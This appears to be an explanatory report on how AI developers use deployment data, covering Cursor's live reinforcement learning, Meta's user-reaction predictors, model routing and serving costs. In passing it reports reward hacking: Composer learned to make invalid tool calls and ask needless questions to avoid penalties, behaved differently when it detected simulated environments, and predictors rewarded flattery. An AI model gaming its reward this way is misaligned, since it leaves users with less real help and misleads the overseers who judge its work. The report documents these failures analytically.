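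Their own figures only modestly support this limit. V14 exceeded it, at 68.1%, yet had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V12 stands out more for the gap between its two reward model scores, which were favorable on user requests and unfavorable on internal ones. Nie and colleagues also watch for such gaps. With only one clear failure among eight releases, it is hard to tell which warning sign is better. In any case, Meta discovered the problem only by testing the model on users.

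### Why most user signals stayed out of the reward

Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions to its characters. It decided not to use any of them as a reward in reinforcement learning, because they could predict a reaction without identifying a good response.

Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs up to the answer that follows it, so the thumbs-up predictor favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, which rewards flattery. OpenAI also had a problem with flattery in ChatGPT. The share of positive reactions differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a predictor could do well by recognising the kind of conversation. The predictors also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier, which the latest response could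 not have affected.

Meta kept two of the predictors, but only to help rank candidate replies in rejection sampling. This is safer than reinforcement learning because picking the best of a few replies exploits a predictor's flaws much less than repeatedly pushing the model towards whatever scores well. If a developer does put the signal into the reward, one would expect the second of these problems, the tendency to react at the end, to produce goodbyes like those in Han and colleagues' work.

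Meta took its judgements from annotators and relied on users mostly for requests and testing, perhaps partly because of the subject matter. There is no correct answer for a chat character to give, and users who call a response dull rarely say what would have been better.

### Rewriting the answer after a complaint

Users who complain about an ordinary assistant's answer often say what would have been better. Jin and colleagues turn such complaints into preference pairs, in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. If a user asks for more statistics, for example, the model rewrites its answer to include them, and the rewrite is paired with the original as the preferred response. The researchers also had the model summarize each user's tastes from past conversations, and they included this summary, or "persona", in the training example so that the model would learn that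 this user likes statistics, rather than that everyone does.

They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It uses the same kind of penalty as the Bradley-Terry method but replaces the reward score with a measure of how far training has changed the probability of a response:

penalty = −log σ( β · [ log(π(rewrite) / π₀(rewrite)) − log(π(original) / π₀(original)) ] )

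Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β controls the strength of the effect. At the start, π and π₀ are equal and the penalty is 0.69. With β set to 1, if training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the penalty falls to 0.22.

The conversations came from WildChat, but Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages. They replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B, the small model they were training, to avoid training on the output of GPT models. The same Llama model wrote the rewrites, so it could not improve just by imitating a stronger model, as the trained model could in Liu and colleagues' experiment. But no user had seen the answers that the complaints were now attached to. Llama wrote its answers to fit the surrounding conversation, so many of the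 complaints may still have applied.

As a control, the researchers had the model write new answers without seeing the complaint or its earlier answer. The column for user requests shows how often OpenAI's o3 model rated the result above ChatGPT's original answer in WildChat conversations. The other two columns show results on standard instruction-following tests.

| Training | User requests | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
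|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers without the complaint | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites using the complaint | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Users' complaints account for 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained on user requests, or about 30%, and add almost nothing on the standard tests. So a lab with a list of realistic requests could get most of the improvement without any feedback. Complaints matter more for fitting answers to what particular users want, which the standard tests don't measure.

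Even this benefit depended mostly on strict filtering. Jin and colleagues used an existing reward model to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original, and also removed examples that looked low in quality. The model gained 23.4 points on user requests with this filtering and only 2.5 without it.

The paper's most striking result is in reasoning, where the average score on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 26.5 to 31.8. This experiment had no real users, because the researchers could find no open collection of real conversations about hard reasoning problems. Instead, they took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems from an existing dataset in which people had marked every step as right or wrong. A simulated user pointed to the first wrong step, with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error," and the model rewrote the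 solution.

These simulated users were unusually good at finding mistakes. People who ask an assistant for help with a difficult problem often can't tell which step is wrong, or whether any is. Jin and colleagues didn't compare the result with new solutions written without the hint, so it is unclear how much the hint contributed. The experiment shows that a model can learn from being told where its error is, and that the benefit carries over to questions outside mathematics. It doesn't show whether a public product would supply such hints in large numbers. The training data were also fixed in advance, so nobody has yet shown that the gains would continue if the improved model were returned to users and their new complaints were collected.

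### Learning from the code that programmers keep

Programmers often correct a coding assistant's suggestions themselves, which shows the assistant's developer both that a suggestion was wrong and what the right code was. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used such corrections to train the completion model in CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. Just before the assistant suggests code, the system records the text on either side of the cursor. It waits while the programmer works between those two pieces of text, then saves whatever code is there when the programmer changes the surrounding text or moves to another file. The saved code may be the assistant's suggestion, an edited version of it or something entirely different.

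The saved code is usually too long for a single suggestion, so another language model trims it to a piece a person could check in a few seconds. Further checks remove invalid code, passwords and personal information. The completion model then learns by imitation, without a reward model, to produce the trimmed code from its surroundings. About one in eleven examples contains no code, to teach the model when to suggest nothing.

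Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7%, with a model trained on conventional data, to 35.7%. Dong and colleagues kept the training set at 50,000 examples while they improved how they extracted, trimmed and selected them, so the gain seems to have come more from better processing than from more data. In a separate offline test on Python code, increasing the training set from 30,000 to 200,000 examples did improve the match with real code, though unevenly.

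The acceptance rate may overstate the improvement, because a model can raise it by making no suggestion when it is unsure. The share of all code that came from the assistant is harder to raise this way, and it grew much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The model also learns to imitate quick fixes, because, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, programmers sometimes leave behind code they intend to replace.

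Dong and colleagues argue that such a flywheel gives the company with the widest deployment a lasting advantage, but their results are partly evidence against this. The training data came from developers working at Tencent Cloud, yet the model improved at least as much for external users, whose acceptance rate rose from 25.01% to 37.55%. A company with enough programmers could therefore collect such data through internal deployment before it had any customers. Tencent Cloud's more than 10,000 daily users each made about 273 requests a day, or at least 2.7 million in total. The 50,000 training examples amount to less than 2% of one day's requests.

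## How can a model be retrained on live use within hours?

Tencent's developers improved their completion model over five months. A developer can shorten the retraining cycle to hours if users react to each output within seconds, the product has heavy traffic, and new versions reach users quickly. Code completion suits this well because a programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key and rejects it by continuing to type.

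The fastest retraining loop that any company has described publicly seems to be the one at Cursor, a code editor renamed Grok Build in November 2026, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Its completion model, Tab, runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025).

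### When to show nothing

Unwanted suggestions take time to read and break a programmer's concentration. A model that always suggests something will inevitably make some of them, because the code so far may not reveal what the programmer will do next. A completion system therefore has to decide when to show nothing.

GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, originally left this decision to a separate filter. In *copilot internals*, Thakkar took apart Copilot's editor extension and found a small statistical model that computed a score from 11 inputs, including the programming language, whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and the last character before the cursor. An opening parenthesis raised the score, since more code had to follow, and a closing one lowered it. If the score was below 15%, the editor didn't send a request to the language model. GitHub (2023)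 reported that a filter of this kind reduced unwanted suggestions by 4.5%.

The right threshold depends on how much time a suggestion costs and saves. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion*, derived it for programmers using Copilot. Showing a suggestion costs the time to wait for it and read it. If the programmer accepts it, it saves the time to write the code by hand, minus the time to fix the suggestion. It is therefore worth showing only if

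chance of acceptance > (waiting + reading) / (writing by hand − fixing)

Suppose a suggestion appears instantly, takes 2 seconds to read and 4 seconds to fix, and writing the code without it would take 12 seconds. The threshold is 2 / (12 − 4), or 25%.

Mozannar and colleagues also trained a more elaborate filter on Copilot logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft. On logs set aside for testing, it could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and the programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. But acceptance also depends on things that logs don't record. In a smaller study, 21 programmers labelled what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking about their code or reading documentation. Adding these labels raised prediction accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%.

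A rejection doesn't always mean that a suggestion was useless. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) point out in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* that a rejected suggestion may remind a programmer of a function's name even if the rest is wrong. When they trained their own filter, they counted every suggestion that a programmer had requested by hand as wanted, even if the programmer then rejected it.

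### A reward with a built-in threshold

A filter can block a bad suggestion but can't replace it with a better one. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to produce fewer bad suggestions. Jain explains this with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

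The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. At 40%, the expected reward is 0.15, so the model should show the suggestion. At 10%, it is −0.15, so the model should show nothing. A developer who prefers another threshold, t, can reward acceptance with 1 − t and rejection with −t, which gives an expected reward of p − t. The model doesn't have to state its estimate of p, because training only rewards it for acting as if it had a good one.

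Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether the model could then suggest edits elsewhere in the code. Without a term for size, an accepted suggestion of one word would earn as much as an accepted suggestion of a whole function.

Mozannar and colleagues tested how strong the resulting bias towards short suggestions could be. They trained a model to predict acceptance, then used it to score progressively longer beginnings of the correct solutions to 164 programming problems. When the model was given at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring continuation ended within the first fifth of the solution in over 60 problems. In at least 40, it was a single token, meaning a word or a fragment of one. GitHub had a similar problem in practice. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot for acceptance but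 later also began measuring how many characters programmers accepted and kept.

### Why the data have to be fresh

To turn these rewards into changes to the model, Cursor uses a policy gradient. A "policy" is a rule for choosing actions, and here it is the Tab model. The formula is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ]

The state s is the programmer's code, and the action a is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. The model's weights are θ, π is the probability that the model gives to the action, R is the reward, and J is the average reward. The symbol ∇ means the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest, and E means an average over many cases.

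The training program calculates the change to the weights that would make each suggestion more likely, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results. This makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely, with each rejection counting a third as much as an acceptance.

Showing nothing gets a reward of zero, so those cases drop out of the calculation. The model learns to show nothing only indirectly, when training makes a bad suggestion less likely and the alternatives, including showing nothing, more likely. Because only suggestions affect the calculation, a model that never makes them in some situation can't learn that programmers would now welcome them, so it has to keep some randomness in its choices.

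The method needs on-policy data because the average has to be over actions chosen by the current model. Suppose that in some situation the old model showed suggestion A 80% of the time and suggestion B 20% of the time, and an update reverses these proportions. The old logs contain four times as many reactions to A as to B, although the new model will mostly show B. A developer can correct for this by giving the reactions to B more weight, but the estimate then depends heavily on a few cases. Reweighting also can't show how programmers would have reacted to a suggestion the old model never made.

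Cursor has to release each updated model before it can calculate the next update, because only programmers can supply the rewards. If an automatic check supplied them, Cursor could generate fresh suggestions and score them without involving users. When Jain described the system, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day.

A large user base helps most here. Cursor receives roughly 25 to 33 million requests in 1.5 to 2 hours. Tencent's assistant receives about 2.7 million a day from Tencent Cloud's own developers, so it would need nine to twelve days to receive as many. Cursor may not need all of its requests for an update, but a much smaller product would have to accept noisier or slower updates.

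### What Cursor Tab gained

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. So programmers got fewer interruptions, but the number of suggestions they accepted hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model had made 100 suggestions and programmers had accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and they would still accept about 25, while rejections would fall from 75 to 54.

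GitHub achieved a very similar change without hourly retraining. It recorded internal volunteers' editing sessions and trained its model for predicting a programmer's next edit to imitate them. It then used reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading the suggestions. In A/B tests, the version released in November 2025 showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate.

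The two products had different starting points, so the figures can't establish which method is better. They do show that a company can get this kind of improvement from a conventional release. However, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer, and none was good enough to replace the version from May. It also still had to deploy candidates to find out which one programmers preferred.

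### From completions to an agent

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry out a programmer's request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that took about five hours as of March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version for serious regressions and releases it if the results are good.

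The main argument for using live traffic is that a programmer's computer is easier to simulate than the programmer. A developer can copy a software project and let an agent work on it, but a model that plays the user will get some of the user's reactions wrong. The computer isn't always easy to simulate either. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then behaves differently.

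Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test on users of its "Auto" setting, with these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that persist in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The two measures of quality improved only slightly. If the changes are relative and, for example, 80% of edits persisted before, about 82% would persist afterwards. The figures are the company's own, published without margins of error. They don't show how far the gains would accumulate over months of updates.

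Measuring whether code persists also limits how quickly a model can be retrained. Thakkar found that Copilot's software checked whether accepted code was still there after 15 seconds, 30 seconds, and 2, 5 and 10 minutes. Later checks are more informative, but the longer the model's developer waits for a result, the older the model it applies to.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor Tab's reward was deliberately set to zero when the model showed no suggestion. Composer's reward unintentionally allowed similar ways to avoid a penalty, and the model learned to use two of them during training.

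Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, presumably because it looked like faulty data. An invalid call therefore let Composer avoid a negative reward on a task it was likely to fail. Training made these calls more common until Cursor began counting them as negative examples, which fixed the problem.

The other problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so a question left no bad code to penalize. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward would eventually have made asking worse than editing. Jackson and colleagues write that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they had left the reward alone. They noticed the trend while monitoring the system and changed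 the reward to stabilize the editing rate.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to detect, because real users notice when a model isn't doing its job, whereas a simulation only records a higher score. This is plausible for a user who asks for an edit and gets a needless question. But users' annoyance corrects the model only if the reward captures it. The reward didn't capture it in the case of the questions, so engineers had to notice the trend and repair the reward. A five-hour cycle leaves them less time to do this before a bad behavior becomes more common, although it also lets them release the repair sooner.

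### Why most of the training still happens in simulation

Live training can't produce a good agent from scratch. Cassano explains that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. Cursor therefore first teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulated environments. The live stage is "the cherry on top", according to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides much of the computing infrastructure.

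Simulation also gives more precise feedback. A developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. A common method subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.75, so each success gets 0.25 and each failure gets −0.75. If only 2 succeed, each success gets 0.875. The model therefore learns more from succeeding at a difficult task than at an easy one. A live request produces only one attempt, so if the user is satisfied, the model may have done well or the request may just have been easy. Cursor has to average over very large batches to reduce this noise.

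The live loop is also slower. In simulation, Composer's weights change every 5 to 15 minutes, so 20 to 60 updates fit into one five-hour live cycle. Training in simulation can also continue while new attempts come in, though it then uses slightly outdated data. In the live loop, Cassano says, processors sit idle for long periods while the company waits for data from the current version.

Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* states that Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to build Composer 2, which it released in March 2026. Cursor left this out of its launch announcement, an omission a co-founder later called "a miss". The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes another executive as saying the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. The rest went to Cursor's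 own training, mainly continued pre-training on code and large-scale reinforcement learning in simulation. So the live loop alone can't explain Composer 2's performance, and a company with many users could start such a loop without having developed a frontier model.

It is less clear how many frontier laboratories train this way. Jain wrote in September 2025 that most other providers used fixed datasets or paid annotators and released a new model every few months. In May 2026, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, using both companies' data and techniques. That July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). The collaboration brought Cursor's methods to a frontier laboratory, but it could have relied on stored data rather than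 frequent live updates.

### What changes when tasks take hours

When Jackson and colleagues described Composer, most of its tasks were still short, and users usually reacted to a suggested edit within an hour. The researchers expect agents to work for longer in the background, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

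The training cycle will also have to get longer. If some tasks take eight hours, a five-hour cycle can't include the user's verdict on them. The developer would either train only on shorter tasks or use verdicts on a version of the model it had already replaced. Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen the cycle for this reason, after first shortening it to make training more stable.

Each judgement also has to cover more work. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and makes one serious mistake, and the user rejects the result. The basic policy gradient method applies the same negative reward to all 100 steps, including the 99 good ones. With enough examples, the good steps will also appear in successful attempts, and the misplaced penalties will average out. But this takes more data, while each user is supplying fewer judgements. Working out which steps deserve the reward or the blame is called credit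 assignment.

Cursor reported in May 2026 that credit assignment was becoming harder as attempts grew to hundreds of thousands of tokens. It added a more targeted method for Composer 2.5. For instance, if the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and measures how this changes the model's probabilities for its next output. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the reminder. This corrects the specific mistake, which a score for the whole task can't do. The method also doesn't require a user, and Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as it used for the previous version.

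## Does deployment make training and serving cheaper?

Deployment can lower a developer's costs by supplying data or volume. The developer can use data from live use to train a small model to do work that used to need a large one, or to learn which requests still need the large one. With enough volume, it can also spread the cost of its processors over more answers, but these savings don't come from a data flywheel because they don't depend on training on conversations.

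### How a small model beat GPT-3

The best-known saving from data dates from 2022, when OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a text predictor, into a set of assistants called InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), paid annotators compared the models' answers to requests from OpenAI's customers. They preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about 135 times as many.

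The cost of an answer depends largely on the model's number of parameters. A model of this type does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes, so the small model needs about 2.6 billion operations per token and the large one 350 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the small model needs 2.6 gigabytes of memory and fits easily on one processor, while the large one needs 350 gigabytes, or at least five 80-gigabyte processors.

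Nobody could repeat this saving today, because the original GPT-3 had no post-training and every commercial assistant now has it. The same training also improved the large model. Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, so customers who wanted the best answers still had a reason to pay for the larger model. Annotators' preferences don't measure everything, though. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

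RLHF also took far less computing than pre-training. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second. Pre-training GPT-3 had used 3,640, so reinforcement learning added less than 2%. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on this kind of training was more cost-effective than building larger models.

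Users supplied only part of the data. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers and ranked the models' responses, while customers contributed requests:

| Training stage | Requests written by annotators | Requests from customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

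The customers' requests came from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, not from products that customers had built on them. Customers contributed an average of six requests each to the reinforcement learning stage, which implies only about 5,200 customers. A laboratory didn't need a mass-market product to collect these requests.

Ouyang and colleagues didn't train a version of InstructGPT without these requests, so it is hard to tell how much worse it would have been. They did fine-tune GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. The FLAN model won about 30% of comparisons with the supervised version of InstructGPT, and the T0 model won about 27%. The researchers suggest that public collections contain too many tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of customers' requests,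 while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

So realistic requests probably mattered a great deal. But annotators wrote 89% of the requests used to train the supervised version, which shows that a laboratory can buy realistic requests too. OpenAI had them base some requests on the uses people described when applying for access, and it could have collected those descriptions before it had any customers.

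### Sending each request to the cheapest adequate model

A developer with both a cheap and an expensive model can save money by using the expensive one only where it helps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) describes a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower "thinking" model that reasons at length before it answers, and a router that chooses between them. The router considers the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the task needs tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on live signals, including when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and whether answers were correct.

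If the router sends a fraction q of requests to the expensive model, the average cost of an answer is

q × (cost of expensive answer) + (1 − q) × (cost of cheap answer)

Suppose an expensive answer costs ten times as much as a cheap one, and one request in ten needs it. A perfect router brings the average cost to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, compared with 10 if every request went to the expensive model. If the router also sends another tenth of requests there needlessly, the average rises to 2.8. Users' behavior can help a developer reduce routing mistakes. Someone who gets a quick answer and then switches to the thinking model has probably received too weak an answer. A needlessly slow answer is harder to detect, since the user may simply wait for it.

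After the launch, developers complained of worse performance and many people blamed the router, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that problems with the rollout had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*. Some of the anger was unrelated to routing, as users also found GPT-5's tone "sterile" and missed its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. It also let users override the router by choosing "Fast" or "Thinking" mode, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

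Whether the router saved money depends on the comparison. It was surely cheaper than sending every request to the thinking model, but few users had been doing that. Willison (2025) quotes Altman as saying that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% after the launch, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. These figures count people rather than requests, and some of them may have chosen the thinking model themselves. Still, the router probably increased the use of reasoning, which gave better answers at a higher cost. OpenAI's announcement contains no estimate of savings. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, saw the router as groundwork for raising revenue from ChatGPT's enormous audience, which is separate from lowering costs.

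In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching between models for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. OpenAI said it wanted to give them more control, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). Their requests then went by default to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. For the users who bring in the least money, OpenAI replaced a router trained on live signals with a simple rule that was almost certainly cheaper.

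OpenAI had said from the start that it planned to combine the fast and thinking models into one. It did so for paying users in August 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Removes Text Chat Limit For Free Users* (2026). These users set the amount of thinking with a slider, and free users press a "Think" button. OpenAI could train on these choices, but they also leave part of the routing to the user.

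### Small models trained on live work

Companies with narrower products have reported clearer savings. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* compares the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that originally routed questions in NVInfo, NVIDIA's workplace chatbot, with smaller replacements:

| Model that routes questions | Accuracy | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (original) | 96% | 0.26 seconds |
| Llama 8B, no tuning | 14% | 0.08 seconds |
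| Llama 8B, prompt-tuned | 86% | 0.08 seconds |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 96% | 0.08 seconds |
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned | 94% | not given |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 94% | not given |

Most of the improvement came from prompt-tuning, which changes the prompt but not the model's weights. Fine-tuning then closed the remaining gap with only about 411 training examples, after NVIDIA set aside 40% of its 685 examples for testing.

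Few of these examples came from users pointing out mistakes. The developers started with 729 examples. NVInfo had received the same number of thumbs up, so these were probably decisions by the 70-billion-parameter model that had led to answers users liked. The developers also had a language model check the routing for mistakes. It flagged 140 decisions, but only 32 were wrong, and the developers added corrected versions of those 32 before removing duplicates. The small model therefore seems to have learned mostly by imitating the large one, a technique called distillation. A company could do this before deployment by running the large model on invented questions, though it would have to guess what employees ask.

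The new router took only 0.18 seconds off the chatbot's average response time of about 12 seconds. NVIDIA also replaced the model that rephrases questions, which saved another 0.8 seconds. If these steps run one after the other, the two changes together cut response time by about 8%. As with Cursor's Composer, the shorter wait doesn't show how much money NVIDIA saved.

The new rephrasing model also scored 77.5% on accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the old one, but users contributed almost nothing to this result. The developers picked four real mistakes and used a 405-billion-parameter Llama model to generate 5,000 similar examples. They tested the new model on a tenth of these, so the improvement amounts to about 18 questions out of 500 and could be due to chance. The researchers also have an interest in the outcome, since they work for NVIDIA, built the system with its NeMo software, and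 call NeMo "essential" to the flywheel.

Airbnb tested a larger version of this idea in customer support. Its system, described in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), finds relevant company documents and drafts two replies to a customer's message. A human support agent chooses the better draft, decides whether to use it and explains why. The agent also marks which documents were relevant and adds any the system missed. Airbnb filters these judgements and uses them to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. Staff produce these data as a by-product of serving real customers.

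Forty agents labelled more than 5,000 cases in this way. Airbnb had previously labelled production logs and simulated conversations afterwards, partly in spreadsheets, and needed three months to update its models. With live labels, it needed only weeks. The new models also performed better (all scores are out of 1):

| Measure | Before | Trained on offline labels | Trained on live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
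| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Share of relevant documents found | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Overlap with the documents agents cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |

Offline labels alone produced 60% of the gain in helpfulness and about half of the gain in finding documents. The test may also favour the live labels, because its cases came from the live system.

Live labelling also takes agents' time. The typical times for its four steps add up to almost six minutes per case. At 11 cases a day, that is about an hour of each agent's day, although Airbnb found that these agents stayed about as productive as their colleagues.

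The possible saving in serving costs comes from a separate experiment, in which Zhao and colleagues trained Llama models of several sizes on the live labels. The 3-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score rose from 0.373 to 0.636, slightly above the 0.632 of a 70-billion-parameter model not trained on those labels. By the same rough calculation as for InstructGPT, the smaller model would do about 23 times less arithmetic per token. But it was much worse at citing the right documents, scoring 0.061 against the larger model's 0.105. The 8-billion-parameter model was a better compromise, scoring 0.606 on helpfulness and 0.114 on citations.

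Other models assigned these helpfulness scores, including one that Airbnb had trained on human preferences. A small model may therefore have learned to produce answers that those models score highly without becoming as useful as a large one. Airbnb's main system used neither small model, so the experiment doesn't show that the company saved anything. Like NVIDIA's researchers, Zhao and colleagues were evaluating their own employer's system.

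The NVIDIA and Airbnb projects both suggest that deployment data can save the most on narrow, repetitive work, where a small model needs to learn only one company's questions. Neither project needed many users. Training was also cheap, since NVIDIA used four processors and Airbnb used four for its reply-writing model.

### What volume saves without any learning

Requests also become cheaper to answer when there are more of them, because a processor can work on many at once. The processor has to read all of a model's weights from memory to generate one token. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model might take up 16 gigabytes. NVIDIA's A100, the processor used in both projects, reads roughly 2,000 gigabytes per second and does roughly 300 trillion operations per second.

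Reading the weights takes 16 / 2,000 seconds, or 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, so a processor that handles a single request spends over 99% of its time waiting for data.

Batching reduces this waste. The processor reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token of many answers. With 32 requests in a batch, it produces 32 tokens in little more time than it needs for one, so the cost per token falls almost 32-fold. The cost stops falling at about 150 requests, when the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Long conversations lower this limit because the processor must also store and read data for each one.

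A product much smaller than ChatGPT can fill such batches. If each answer takes 10 seconds, keeping 150 requests in progress requires 15 new ones per second, or about 1.3 million a day. ChatGPT receives roughly 1,900 times as many messages. Once one processor is full, more traffic mainly requires more processors, each about as efficient as the first. The largest models run on many processors at once and need more traffic to fill them, but their savings level off in the same way. NVInfo, by contrast, receives about 2,000 questions a week, or one every five minutes on average, and can rarely batch them.

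Caching saves work on text that the model has already processed. Before a model answers, it processes the whole prompt, which may begin with the same long instructions for every user. If the instructions are 3,000 tokens long and the question is 200, storing the results for the instructions cuts the processing by 94%, from 3,200 tokens to 200. Caching doesn't reduce the work of writing the answer. Storage is limited, so these results are worth keeping only if another request will soon use them, which is more likely with heavy traffic. Within a single conversation, however, caching works just as well for a small company.

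Steady demand also matters because companies pay for processors whether or not they are busy. If processors do useful work 60% of the time instead of 20%, each answer costs a third as much. Random fluctuations in demand even out with more users. The number of requests in a given second typically varies by about 10% for a service that expects 100, but by about 1% for one that expects 10,000. Daily peaks even out only if users live in different time zones or the company has other work for quiet hours.

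Large companies can also spread fixed costs over more usage. An engineer who makes serving 1% cheaper saves little for a start-up. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so the same improvement would have saved it about $24 million. This gives the largest companies a reason to pursue small efficiencies that others ignore.

Smaller companies can get many of the other savings by renting from a hosting company, which combines the demand of many customers. If those customers use the same open model, the host can also process their requests in the same batch. Volume therefore gives a laboratory more of an advantage over rivals with little traffic than over smaller rivals that still have substantial traffic.

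### How much of algorithmic progress comes from deployment?

Comparing these savings with overall progress requires knowing how much deployment contributes to algorithmic efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls one model more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less compute, in training or in use. It treats algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of progress. Savings from batching don't count as algorithmic progress in this sense if the model does the same calculations with less wasted processor time.

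*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of four or five each year, depending on which family of Llama models is used for calibration. The estimates are very uncertain, and the wider of the two 95% intervals runs from no improvement to a tenfold one. They also combine any effect of user data with every other improvement in training. The researchers excluded distilled models because distillation uses compute that doesn't appear in the final training run, so the estimates wouldn't reflect a saving like NVIDIA's.

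*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) breaks progress down by cause, but only for pre-training. At 2023 levels of compute, it attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gain to replacing the LSTM, an older model design, with the transformer, which today's language models use. It attributes most of the rest to training smaller models on more text with the same compute. The 72% is a share of the logarithm of the gain, because efficiency improvements multiply. If the total gain were 22,000-fold, an earlier estimate for a decade of progress, the transformer would account for about 1,300-fold and everything else together for about 16-fold.

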